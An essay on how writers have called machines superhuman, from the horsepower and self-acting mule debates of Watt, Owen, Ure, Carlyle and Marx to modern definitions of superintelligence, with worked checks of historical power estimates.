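# How writers have described machines as superhuman, from steam power to superintelligence

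## What it means to call a machine superhuman

A machine is superhuman when it does something better than people do. By that definition, superhuman machines are very old and mostly unremarkable. But the word has also come to mean a machine that outthinks everyone at everything, and writers have moved between the two meanings for more than two hundred years. In the 1780s, builders of steam engines compared their engines with horses. Victorian writers compared machines with workmen, mathematicians and, after Darwin, rival species. Since 1945, writers have usually compared machines with the human mind.

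Calling a machine superhuman can mean at least four things: that it has more force than a person, that its work is finer or faster, that it calculates better, or that it is more intelligent in general. People easily shift from one meaning to another. Machines have long surpassed people in the first three ways, but people have rarely seen those machines as superior beings.

### Stronger, more skilful, better at sums

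A crane can lift far more than a person can, but nobody takes it for a higher form of life. Greek builders hoisted marble with cranes twenty-five centuries ago. The most powerful Roman and medieval cranes ran on men treading inside wheels or animals turning windlasses, and Vaclav Smil's *Cranes Lift More Than Their Weight* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020) puts their capacity at between 1 and 5 tonnes. The largest shipbuilding crane today lifts 20,000 tonnes.

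A power loom passes the thread across the cloth faster than a hand weaver can, and keeps the weave even all day. Such machines frightened people whose living they threatened. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, name working conditions as a driving concern of the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s. A weaver could lose his trade to a loom without thinking the loom was wiser than he was.

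A pocket calculator is better than any accountant at long division. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) classes it, along with software that predicts how proteins fold, as a "savant", a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Morris and colleagues' scale of AI performance, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), instead puts calculator software at level 0, "No AI". The scale's top level is for systems that outperform all humans, as a calculator does at arithmetic.

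Chess computers are a difficult case for the term "superhuman". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, some people reacted as if to a superior being. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls a Newsweek headline, "The Brain's Last Stand", and people who saw in the result "mankind's submission before the almighty computer". Others were less impressed. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second, but Kasparov judged it "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". Chess programs that anyone can run on a phone now play far better than people. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts chess programs at about 3600 on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players, compared with Magnus Carlsen's best of 2882.

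Kasparov's joke comparing Deep Blue to an alarm clock is a weaker argument than it sounds. The computer scientist Drew McDermott answered this kind of argument in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will build it out of small, unintelligent steps. Neurons presumably work this way, he added, and grandmasters are unaware of most of their own thinking. So searching blindly doesn't prove that a machine is stupid. The better reason not to defer to Deep Blue is that it did nothing but play chess.

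Definitions of general superiority therefore require breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) points out that the definition needs this breadth because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, excludes two of the company's own best-known systems as too narrow: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

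Only the claim of general intelligence is in dispute. Most of the texts in this history make that claim, rely on it or are wrongly read as making it. Three questions help to distinguish them: what the writer compares the machine with, what is supposed to improve the machine, and who is supposed to control it.

### Compared with what

In August 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds, so the robot is superhuman if the measure is time over 100 metres and the comparison is with the fastest human ever. But the sport scientists in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) say it did not run like Bolt or anyone else, and the roboticists in Popa's report consider sprinting the easy part of their problem. Kasparov makes the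 point more generally in the interview that Friedel excerpts, saying that chess turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while picking up an object, which any toddler can do, turned out to be extraordinarily hard.

A writer who calls a machine superhuman judges it against some human quantity, the standard of comparison. The claim can be true on one standard and false on another. In the 1850s the engineer William Fairbairn developed a harbour crane that lifted 60 tonnes, powered only by four men turning winches. The mechanism multiplied their force more than 600 times. Ignoring friction, each man needed to push no harder than it takes to hold up 25 kilograms, but he had to move his handle more than 600 metres to raise the load by one metre. The crane therefore far exceeded four men in force but not in work, which is force multiplied by distance, because the men supplied all the work.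 A steam crane does exceed them in work, and the engine-builders' unit, horsepower, measures how fast an engine does work.

The meaning of "superhuman" also depends on which people the machine is compared with. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, it means better than 100% of humans. Deep Blue sits one level lower, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, even though it beat the world chess champion. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for artificial superintelligence, which must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. They specify a date because better tools and textbooks make people more capable. Without a cut-off, they note, humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

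*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term and gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that scored at or above human level on the bar exam for American lawyers. That score did not show that GPT-4 could practise law as a human lawyer does. People who pass the exam tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs, but nobody had established that the same holds for a machine. Even Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, does not judge every position better than a human, although it beats every human at chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that a human player can recognise as a dead draw, because the extra pieces on one side have nothing useful to do. Stockfish scored it as winning until someone played the moves out.

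Standards also shift once a machine has met them. After Deep Blue won the opening game of an earlier match with Kasparov, in 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told a reporter, in a story that The Spokesman-Review carried, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He had concluded that it did not. Such a shift is sometimes just a way to avoid giving a machine credit, but it may also be honest learning. People had assumed that only a thinker could play chess well, and Hofstadter gave up that assumption when a machine showed that there was another way. Historians can go wrong when they read an old text that treats chess or arithmetic as the highest form of thought and suppose that its author was predicting the machines we have.

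Some researchers would stop measuring machines against humans altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human-level benchmarks confine testing to the tasks people happen to do, and that researchers should measure how fast a system adapts to a new task. That may well be good advice for engineers, but it is hard to follow completely. Even the paper's own definition starts with a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

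### Improved by what

Writers who say that machines will surpass people nearly always say that machines are improving, but they disagree about why. Some credit inventors, or competition among the firms that pay them. Others point to something like natural selection, or expect machines to design their own successors. The cause matters because the improvement will last only as long as whatever drives it, and a writer who has only observed past improvement can wrongly assume that it must continue.

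Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available for AI after allowing for better software, grows about tenfold a year. They base this on three yearly trends. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together these make 11.25, which they round down to 10. Over ten years that compounds to a factor of 10 billion. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms alone would give a factor of at least 4 a year by their reckoning, or about a million over the decade. The ten-thousandfold difference depends on investors spending more every year, which they may not do.

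The shape of the growth curve also matters. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. But if the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Growth whose rate keeps rising in this way is called hyperbolic, and mathematicians call the point where it becomes infinite a singularity.

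The term *technological singularity* applies the word to a point at which technical change becomes so fast, or those producing it so intelligent, that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. The usual mechanism, proposed by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, is that machines design better machines. Most people who use the term do not mean that anything literally becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues remark that it is now used for any rapid take-off, whatever the mathematics. They add that friction in finite natural systems typically slows growth long before the infinite point, producing an S-curve, and that it is unknown where this slowing would begin for AI. The early part of an S-curve can look just like an exponential, so a writer halfway up cannot easily tell which curve it is.

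### Controlled by whom

Control over a machine can mean being able to switch it off. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes a short story in which a man leaps to turn off a computer, and lightning from a cloudless sky kills him and fuses the switch shut. Most people picture losing control this way.

A machine called superhuman can also have an owner who decides what it does. Prospect's *The next move* put this well at a time when people were asking what the machines' next move would be: "The answer is that they will not make one. We will." Kasparov wanted a third match against Deep Blue, but IBM had the publicity it was after and shut the project down. Deep Blue was the strongest chess player in the world, by the result of its last match, but IBM decided whether it would play again.

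Whether "we" control a machine also depends on who "we" are. IBM could switch off Deep Blue, but no chess player could stop the cheap chess programs that followed from changing the game. Kasparov observed that people were starting to play more like computers. Control can therefore also mean a society's power to choose which machines it builds and how it lives with them, and a society can lack that power even over a machine with a working switch and a lawful owner.

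*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Academic specialists mostly reject it in favour of "social shaping", the idea that laws, markets and the choices of particular groups decide what technology becomes. But politicians and engineers talk like determinists all the time. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary takes the US senator Bernie Sanders as an example. In a 2025 video, Sanders spoke of AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. Yet he also called for a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the rich, so he evidently thinks people can choose what follows from the machines, if not whether they come. Many of the older texts combine the two views in the same way, so deterministic language alone is not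 enough to call an author a determinist.

Zachary has some sympathy for the determinists. He quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who complained some 25 years ago that theories of social shaping are useful for studying choices already made but "distinctly impotent" for matters we face now. The philosopher Yuk Hui leans against determinism. Technology and Society's *Acting Upon Us* uses Hui's term "technodiversity" for the principle that technology need not follow one path for the whole world. A history of texts can't settle that argument, but it can show when writers described something as inevitable that was, at the time, somebody's decision.

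### Who wrote the texts, and in what spirit

The surviving texts are mostly British, American and European, partly because of where people have looked. Taylor and Dorin say that they searched mainly in English and may have missed sources in other languages. They also say that young white men wrote most of what they found, which may have tilted the collection towards dystopia. A shortage of texts from China or India in a history like this one is poor evidence about what people there thought of machines.

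The texts also range from engineers' tables and scientific papers to newspaper letters, satires, plays and pulp magazine stories. A satirist who announces the reign of the machines may be mocking factory owners, Darwin's critics or Darwin himself. Storytellers need a plot, so they may not expect the futures they describe. In 1932 the American writer John W. Campbell published a story in which intelligent machines live in peace with humanity and outlast it after an alien invasion. In 1935 he published another, in which a machine looks after a human-like people so well that they decay, and then leaves them so that they can learn to manage alone. The difference between the two stories doesn't show that Campbell changed his mind about the future of machines.

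## Measuring engines in horses and men, 1780s to 1830s

In February 1777 James Watt listed the steam engines that he and his partner, Matthew Boulton, had built. The list, printed in the Hopkin Thomas Project's history of the firm, gives the width of each engine's cylinder and, for the pumping engines, how high they raised water. The engine at Bloomfield Colliery had a 50-inch cylinder and lifted water 85 to 112 yards. A mine owner could use such figures because he knew how deep his water lay, but they would have been almost useless to a brewer.

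The firm's way of charging had the same drawback. Boulton and Watt asked for a third of what a customer saved on coal by replacing an older engine, but a customer whose machines were driven by horses had no engine to replace and no coal to save. In June 1775 Samuel Rowe of Macclesfield asked for a "Steam-wheel" to turn a silk mill then driven by horses, and Boulton replied that he could not yet be precise. In 1781 Watt patented ways of getting rotary motion from an engine. After that an engine could do most of what a horse did in a mill, and the obvious question for a buyer was how many horses it would replace.

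### Watt's horse

Watt's horse walked in a circle of 12 feet radius, turning a mill wheel 144 times an hour, so it covered about 181 feet a minute. Watt judged that it pulled with a force of 180 pounds. Multiplying the two gives about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute, where a foot-pound is the work of raising one pound by one foot. In another account, Watt tested a brewery horse in 1782 and got 32,400. Boulton and Watt settled on 33,000 foot-pounds a minute in 1783, which is still the definition of a horsepower.

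Other engineers estimated a horse's power differently. John Smeaton put it at 22,916 foot-pounds a minute and John Desaguliers at 44,000. By Smeaton's figure, a ten-horsepower engine did the work of more than fourteen horses. A seller had good reason not to base his unit on a weak horse, because a customer who replaced ten horses with a ten-horsepower engine and got the work of eight would complain. Later agricultural advice supports Watt's choice, suggesting that a horse can keep up about one horsepower through a working day, though it can produce nearly fifteen for a few seconds.

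Horsepower understated how many horses an engine could replace. Thomas Savery, an earlier engine-builder, had pointed out in 1702 that a mine that needed two horses working at a time had to keep ten or twelve, because horses tire. An engine that matched the two at work could therefore replace all ten or twelve. *Second Patent* quotes Watt as writing that in most great manufactories his engines now "supply the place of water, wind and horse mills".

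Some people objected to engines taking over their work. In 1783 Boulton planned a steam corn mill in London, partly to advertise the new engines, and the city's millers opposed it. Boulton answered that their argument would also forbid any machine "whereby men's labour is saved", and eventually even water mills, so that people would have to grind corn by hand again. The Albion Mill opened in 1786 and could grind enough corn in a week for 150,000 people. It burned down in 1791, and The Hopkin Thomas Project attributes the fire to arsonists.

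### From horses to men

Horsepower suited engine buyers, but writers who wanted to impress the public measured engines in men. The French engineer Charles Dupin, who began touring British industry in 1816, calculated how many workmen would match the power of Britain's engines. The Wesleyan-Methodist Magazine's *British Mechanical Powers* cited him in 1822. A modern index lists that report under both steam power and nationalism. Dupin later wrote about his own country's productive strength in *Forces productives et commerciales de la France* (1827).

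A healthy person can sustain about a tenth of a horsepower, so ten labourers to one horsepower is a fair round number for converting an engine's power into men. But the amount of work a man can do in a day varies. The physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had already studied the question, and his *On Several Experiences* treats the amount as depending on how the man uses his strength. Horses vary too, so a writer can get very different figures for the same engine by choosing a different horse.

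In *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated* (1840), Dionysius Lardner reckoned that a bushel of coal, burned in a Cornish pumping engine, raised 50,000 tons of water by one foot, and that this equalled a day's work by 100 horses. He based a horse's daily work on a fast stage-coach horse, which pulled against a quarter of a hundredweight (28 pounds) for eight miles. Lardner put that at 1,000 tons raised one foot, which would make the bushel equal to 50 horses, not 100. The correct figure is about 530 tons, which gives 95 horses, close to his 100.

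The choice of horse matters much more than the slip. Watt's horse, walking round its mill for eight hours, does the equivalent of raising about 7,000 tons by a foot. Lardner's bushel of coal does as much work as seven such horses do in a day. A coach horse uses most of its effort to move itself quickly, so comparing a pump with one makes the pump look much more powerful.

Lardner's comparison with the Great Pyramid is more misleading. The Greek historian Herodotus said that building it took 100,000 men twenty years, and Lardner calculated that about 480 tons of coal would raise the same materials to the same height. But the coal would only lift the stones, while the men also had to quarry, shape and haul them. Lifting was a small part of the work. The stone in a pyramid rises on average by a quarter of the pyramid's height, here about 125 feet. At the weight Lardner gave for the pyramid,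 100,000 men each working at a tenth of a horsepower for ten hours a day could in principle have lifted the stone in about eight days.

### Owen's forty to one

Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, made the most extravagant of these comparisons. He had been asking why a country with so many new machines had so many people out of work, and a committee of local gentlemen invited him to propose a remedy. In his *Report to the County of Lanark* (1820), he estimated that the ratio of Britain's new productive power to the manual labour of the whole population of Great Britain and Ireland was "at least, as forty to one". He wrote that it could easily become 100 to one, and that the power of creating wealth could go on advancing "in an accelerating ratio". He offered no mathematical law for the acceleration, though later writers would.

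Owen thought this power was already enough "to saturate the world with wealth", yet workers could no longer afford even the comforts their labour had once bought them. He concluded that the problem was distribution. Factories could make far more than before, but people could buy only what their wages allowed, so goods piled up unsold and employers dismissed the people who might have bought them. Owen blamed society, rather than the machines, for having "neglected to make the proper arrangements", which meant that society could still make them.

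Owen's remedies were odd, and one of them borrowed the engineers' method. He wanted human labour to replace gold and silver as the standard of value. He expected critics to object that workers differ too much for anyone to fix an average, and replied that engineers had already averaged the strength of men and horses, which vary just as much, and used both to measure "inanimate powers". By the same reasoning, an average man's labour could measure the value of a coat. Owen also wanted farmers to replace the plough with the spade, partly because he thought it prepared the soil better, and the change would have employed a great many people.

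### Checking the figure

Owen admitted that he lacked "proper data", and he did not show his calculations. The simplest reading is that the engines did as much physical work as forty times the country's labourers. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) collects the estimates needed to test this. England had about 35,000 to 40,000 nominal horsepower of stationary steam in 1800. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that the whole United Kingdom had 239,200 in 1838, using data he called "sketchy".

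At ten labourers to a horsepower, the engines of 1800 did the work of at most 400,000 men, and those of 1838 the work of about 2.4 million. Great Britain and Ireland had about 21 million people in 1821. Suppose only 6 million of them did manual work, a low guess that favours Owen. Forty times that number is 240 million, which is about 100 times the figure for 1838 and at least 600 times the figure for 1800.

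The horsepower figures are too low, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. *Nominal* horsepower is a rule of thumb based on cylinder size and an assumed low steam pressure, so it understates engines' actual power. The engineer William Rankine estimated in 1859 that the true figure was between one and a half and five times the nominal one, with the lowest multiple for older engines. Even if we multiply the 1838 figure by one and a half, and assume that von Tunzelmann missed half the engines and that each engine ran for twice as many hours a day as a man works, the total is about 14 million men, still seventeen times too few.

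Owen's 240 million men are equivalent to 24 million horsepower. Bottomley estimates that in 1870, after half a century of rapid growth, the United Kingdom had only about 3.3 million horsepower of stationary steam power, a figure 60% above the previous standard estimate.

So Owen may have asked how many hand workers it would take to make everything British industry now made, and he probably wasn't counting energy. He knew cotton spinning, where a few people tending machines produced as much thread as a crowd with spinning wheels. His wording also fits a count of workers better, since he writes of "mechanical and chemical power" and of improvements in every kind of industry. Chemical bleaching, for example, saved the long time linen used to lie in the open air, and needed hardly any horsepower.

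A later American survey, in which the US Department of Labor compared hand and machine methods of doing the same jobs in 1899, supports the distinction between labour saved and energy used. According to Bottomley, mechanising a job cut the time it took by 85%, and only a third of that gain came from steam and other inanimate power. Counting labour saved therefore gives a much bigger number than counting energy.

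Cutting the time by 85% means that each worker does nearly seven times as much, which is still far short of forty. The survey also covered jobs that had been mechanised, and it came eighty years after Owen wrote. In 1820 most people still dug, built, carried and cleaned by hand, so a few trades would have had to account for nearly the whole ratio. If a quarter of a million people worked with the new machines, each would have had to do the work of almost a thousand hand workers.

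Counting replaced workers is also misleading because many of them would never have been hired. People bought so much machine-made thread because it was cheap. Lardner makes the same mistake when he calculates that carrying 240 railway passengers a day each way between Liverpool and Birmingham by coach would take 3,800 horses. Nobody would have kept that many horses, and most of the passengers would have stayed at home. I think Owen's ratio counts displaced labour and exaggerates it enormously.

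Owen's argument holds even without his number, because it requires only that industry could make more while workers could buy less. Whether machines caused the unemployment is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from France. *The impact of mechanisation on wages and employment* uses two nineteenth-century censuses of French industry to compare industries that adopted steam with industries that did not. The industries that adopted steam already had many workers and high labour costs, which suggests that employers wanted to save on wages. Yet those industries ended up with more workers than the others, and paid them better. This is evidence against a general rule that steam destroyed jobs, though an industry average can hide hand workers who lost their livelihoods and never found new ones.

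### What steam was worth

There was still little steam power in 1820. Economic historians have tried to measure how much it mattered by calculating a "social saving", the extra cost of producing the same goods by the next best method, usually water or wind. Von Tunzelmann found that in 1800 Britain could have replaced all its stationary engines at a cost of about 0.2% of national income. Nicholas Crafts later put the saving from steam at 0.02% of GDP for 1800 to 1830, 0.3% for 1830 to 1850 and 1.2% for 1850 to 1870.

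Bottomley objects to both the data and the method. The data come largely from government factory inspectors, who until 1860 counted only textile mills. For Suffolk in 1850, they recorded three engines totalling 17 nominal horsepower. Bottomley went through makers' registers, newspapers and trade directories and found 66 engines totalling 697 horsepower.

The objection to the method is that it assumes steam could always have been replaced at some price, when often there was no practical substitute. From 1875 four pumping stations lifted London's sewage with a combined 2,528 horsepower. A better than average water wheel gave 40 horsepower, and London's small rivers could not have turned sixty such wheels. Even the market town of Bury St Edmunds needed about 8 horsepower to raise its drinking water, and its river had too little fall to supply that.

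This reply is strong for the later nineteenth century but weaker for Owen's time. All these pumps date from after 1850, and Suffolk had only 16 known engines as late as 1837. Bottomley concedes that he has less evidence of steam's contribution during the industrial revolution as traditionally dated, from about 1760 to 1830. In 1820 steam was probably still a small part of the economy.

### Too great for human power, too delicate for human touch

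The mathematician Charles Babbage, who toured workshops for ten years while having a calculating engine built, anticipated Bottomley's point about substitutes. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), his chapter on forces too great for human power and operations too delicate for human touch explains why an engine is not simply a large number of men.

An engine applies its whole force where its owner wants it, whereas ten thousand men pull less than ten thousand times as hard as one. The men have to pull at the same moment and at the same point, and their employer can hardly tell whether each is doing his best. When workmen in St Petersburg moved a block of granite weighing over 1,400 tons for the statue of Peter the Great, a drummer stood on top to keep them together. Men also eat, so a larger crew needs more transport for its food.

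With Joseph Bramah's hydraulic press, a single worker could produce a pressure of 1,500 atmospheres, and one such press had burst a wrought-iron cylinder three inches thick. Like Fairbairn's hand-worked harbour crane, the press multiplied the force a man could exert but not the work he could do.

A machine cannot be compared to a number of men when its work is too delicate for people to do by hand. Even the best cotton thread has tiny loose fibres that spoil the look of muslin, and Babbage says that cutting them off one by one is "quite impossible". Manufacturers instead ran the cloth quickly over a cylinder of dull red-hot iron, which burned away the fibres before the cloth itself could get hot enough to catch fire.

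Babbage also openly valued machinery because it guarded against "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". The machine thus helped the master control the workman, an idea that the chemist Andrew Ure soon made central to his account of the factory.

### Machines and the ranking of peoples

Writers could use the same comparisons to set one people above another. The historian Michael Adas argues in *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989) that Europeans came to judge other societies by their machinery, and took their own as proof of superiority. Babbage's first chapter fits this thesis, opening with the claim that nothing distinguishes Britain from other countries more than its tools and machines. He then describes "the luxurious natives of the East" and "the ruder inhabitants of the African desert" as both indebted to British looms. Lardner called the steam engine "the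 exclusive offspring of British genius" and credited it with carrying civilisation to the ends of the earth.

Babbage's evidence was the price of cloth. British ships carried Indian cotton halfway round the world to Lancashire mills, which wove it into cloth that merchants sold in India for less than local weavers could charge. This showed that British manufacturers could make cloth more cheaply, but not that its buyers were less civilized than its makers.

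## The factory as a self-acting giant, 1829 to 1870s

The cotton-spinning mule had several hundred spindles on a carriage that rolled back and forth. Rollers fed loose cords of cotton to the spindles, and the carriage ran out about five feet, drawing the cotton thin while the spindles twisted it into thread. As the carriage ran back, the spindles wound up the thread. From the 1790s, water wheels and steam engines supplied part of the power, but the return run still needed a skilled man.

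He first turned the spindles briefly backwards to free the thread coiled round their bare tips. Then he pushed the carriage home, lowering a wire to guide the threads and turning a wheel so that the spindles wound exactly as fast as the carriage gave up thread. The right speed kept changing, because the thread built up into a cone, and one turn at the thick end took up more thread than one turn near the point. The threads broke if he wound too fast, and went slack and snarled if he wound too slowly.

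Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, built a mule that did all of this by itself. He patented it in 1825 and a much better version in 1830. In the later version, a toothed quarter-circle swung as the carriage came in, which varied the speed of the spindles. People called such a machine *self-acting* because it carried out and regulated its own motions, though somebody still had to mend the broken threads.

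### The Iron Man

The mill owners wanted this machine because of a strike. Andrew Ure gives their side in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), a defence of the factory system. Spinners around Hyde and Stalybridge had stopped work. Several owners feared losing their trade to France and America, so they asked Roberts's firm for a mule that would free them from the strikers. Roberts knew little about spinning, but he had a working machine within a few months.

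Spinners called the self-acting mule the Iron Man, and Ure liked the name. He described the machine as "apparently instinct with the thought, feeling, and tact of the experienced workman". The word "apparently" is a qualification, since Ure didn't believe that the mule thought, and he owned drawings that showed every lever and pulley in it. He also called it a "Herculean prodigy" that, while still in its cradle, had strangled "the Hydra of misrule", meaning the spinners' union.

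When Ure compared the mule with a skilled spinner, he considered both its skill and the fact that it would never strike. He wrote that the more skilful a workman is, the more "self-willed and intractable" he tends to become, and the worse he fits into a mechanical system. He admired Anthony Strutt, who ran the engineering side of a large cotton firm and refused to hire any man who had served a regular apprenticeship. Strutt had a ploughboy turn iron shafts weighing several tons, and relied on the lathe for precision.

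Ure defined a factory in the strictest sense as "a vast automaton, composed of various mechanical and intellectual organs", the intellectual organs being people. He thought that inventing the machines had been easier than training people to keep time with them, and credited Richard Arkwright, the pioneer of the cotton mill, with doing both. Although Ure called the factory an automaton, he kept its owner in view. He praised even the longer hand-controlled spinning mules because they let an owner get rid of troublesome spinners and become "once more master of his mill". He concluded that whenever owners of capital used science, they would make "the refractory hand of labour" docile.

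In July 1835, a reviewer in The Spectator granted that Ure knew manufacturing and the condition of the workers, but thought he lacked "grasp of mind".

### What happened to the spinners

Ure expected mills with self-acting mules to replace most of their male spinners with adolescents and children. One mill owner near Stockport told the government's factory commissioners that he would save £50 a week by dispensing with nearly forty spinners, who earned about 25 shillings each. That is the men's entire pay, so his estimate omits the wages of whoever would mind the new machines. Another Stockport mill ran six self-actors with six youths, at 14 shillings a week, and two young boys.

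By Ure's count, self-actors drove between 300,000 and 400,000 spindles in more than sixty mills by December 1834. Britain then had roughly nine million cotton spindles, so he declared their success prematurely. The machines also spun only coarse and medium yarn. Fine thread broke too easily, so mills kept spinning it on mules that were driven by an engine but controlled by hand. Machine makers built these hand-controlled mules in considerable numbers until the 1860s.

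Many spinners lost their jobs in the 1830s, more because owners had been lengthening their ordinary mules than because of the Iron Man. One man with a pair of the longer mules could do the work of two or three. Ure himself estimated that the number of well-paid spinners had fallen by perhaps half relative to the number of spindles.

Ure was largely wrong about the men, because in most Lancashire mills a grown man ran the self-actors. He was now called a "minder", and he worked a pair of mules with one or two younger assistants, the piecers, whom he paid out of his own earnings. Ure was also wrong about the union. In 1870 the minders and the remaining hand-mule spinners formed an amalgamated union that became one of the strongest in Britain.

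Labour historians disagree about why the minders survived. William Lazonick argued in 1979 that employers kept them mainly as supervisors, because a minder whose pay depended on his team's output would recruit the boys and drive them hard. Mary Freifeld replied in 1986 that the machine still needed a craftsman. Roberts's mechanism could not fully adjust itself while the base of each cone was forming, so the minder had to correct it, and he spoiled the yarn if he misjudged the correction. Both explanations may be true, since the same man could supervise the boys and adjust the machine.

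The minders' jobs lasted partly because Lancashire's mills were slow to take up ring spinning, a simpler continuous process. Leunig, in *New Answers To Old Questions*, attributes this slowness between 1880 and 1913 mainly to demand. Lancashire made far more fine yarn than other places, and mules spun it better.

### Mechanical in head and in heart

The essayist Thomas Carlyle began *Signs of the Times* (1829) with weavers who had lost their shuttles to a machine's "iron fingers" and an inventor who hatched chickens by steam, but he was worried about something other than jobs. He was glad that machines could feed and clothe people better, and he left economists to explain why the gap between rich and poor was growing.

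Carlyle was alarmed that people had begun to treat everything else as machinery too. He complained that schools taught by systems any teacher could operate, that anyone with a truth to tell first had to appoint a committee and eat a public dinner, and that politicians thought a well-built constitution would make a people happy, whatever the people were like. "Men are grown mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand," he wrote. He thought they had lost faith in what one person could do alone and valued only what they could measure or use. He even called the calculus a mill that ground out the answer while the mathematician turned the handle.

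Ure described a machine that had come to resemble a workman, while Carlyle thought people were coming to resemble machines, however clever or simple the machines were. Carlyle believed the damage could be undone. He compared Mechanism to a glass bell that imprisoned people but could be broken with one bold stroke, and he thought it might yet become a "pliant, all-ministering servant".

Timothy Walker, a young American lawyer, answered Thomas Carlyle in "Defence of Mechanical Philosophy", published in the *North American Review* in 1831. Walker held that machines free the mind, because people who spend all day getting food and shelter have no time to think. If machinery could supply every bodily need without human labour, he saw nothing to stop everyone from becoming a philosopher, poet or artist.

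Carlyle had already granted that machines could make people better off, but he doubted that people who had learned to value only results would do anything worthwhile with the time they gained. Walker assumed that people would gain this time and use it well.

Ure offered some evidence for Walker's view, without naming him. A mule spinner had told a factory commissioner that he had read several books while his spindles ran, and the men who watched the lace machines at Derby seemed so much at ease that they could have studied the sciences. But the spinner's reading was not really leisure, because he did it at work between broken threads, and Ure's own table of working hours puts English cotton workers at 69 hours a week.

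### A paradise by wind and tide

In *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men, without Labor* (1833), J. A. Etzler, a German immigrant in Pittsburgh, promised to show how, within ten years, everyone could live in a palace without working or paying. Machines would level mountains and drain swamps, and families would cross the ocean on floating islands with gardens. Wind, tides, waves and sunshine would supply all the power.

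Etzler measured this power in men, as writers on engines had. He imagined a wall of sails 200 feet high and a mile long, with an area of about a million square feet. He put the wind's average power at one horsepower per 100 square feet, or 10,000 horsepower for the wall. At ten men to a horse, that equaled 100,000 men, which he doubled to 200,000 because men must rest for half the day. One such wall on each of the globe's 200 million square miles would do the work of 40 trillion men.

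Etzler's calculation starts from a plausible figure. A steady wind of about eleven miles an hour carries one horsepower through every 100 square feet, although no sail can catch all of it. But each wall of sails slows the wind that reaches the next. Spread over the whole globe, his total comes to about 2.9 watts per square metre, which is more than the roughly 2 watts per square metre that drive all the world's winds, at every height.

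Henry David Thoreau reviewed the book's second English edition in *Paradise (to Be) Regained* (1843) and found a worse mistake. Etzler had used average figures for the wind and the tide but the greatest height for the waves, which made the waves a hundred times as powerful as the wind that raises them. Thoreau also distrusted the comparison of wind with horses. He suspected that a real horse would pull a loaded wagon further in a year than the wind would push it with a sail ten feet square, the size Etzler equated with one horse.

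Thoreau's review was partly mocking, but he said that the book had enlarged his ideas, and he agreed that people made poor use of the wind. He contrasted a reformer who means to reform himself and trusts that circumstances will follow with one who "will reform nature and circumstances, and then man will be right". Etzler was plainly the second. Thoreau's main complaint, near the end of the review, was that Etzler aimed only at comfort. He thought that people had to reform themselves and that no engine could do it for them.

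In November 1843, the month the review appeared, Etzler announced in a letter that he was leaving for England, where supporters had invited him to put his inventions into practice (letter reprinted in Libertarian Labyrinth's *John Adolphus Etzler and Andreas Bernardus Smolnikar*). The inventions never worked well enough to replace anybody's labour. Some of his English followers emigrated to Venezuela to found a colony on his principles, but it collapsed.

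### Whose power it is

Karl Marx began his chapter on machinery, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), with John Stuart Mill's doubt that the inventions made so far had lightened anyone's daily work. Marx answered that owners buy machines to make goods more cheaply, and so to get more unpaid work out of each day, not to lighten the work. He had worked out much of this argument earlier in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he did not publish. He wrote their best-known pages on machinery, now called the "Fragment on Machines", in February 1858. *Marx against Marx* traces that title to an Italian translation of 1964.

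Marx began his account of machinery with the tool and considered the engine secondary. At a spinning wheel, the foot supplies the power while the hand does the spinning. German employers once tried to have one person work two wheels at once, but Marx said people who could spin two threads were almost as scarce as two-headed men. The spinning jenny, an early hand-powered machine, had at least twelve spindles from the start. Once a mechanism held the tools, the number of human hands no longer limited how many tools could work together. In *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* he added that the quantity of thread then stopped depending on how hard or how deftly anyone worked. Whether a man, a donkey or a steam engine turned the machine was a later question, so if Marx was right, the engine-builders who rated engines in horsepower were measuring the less important part of the change.

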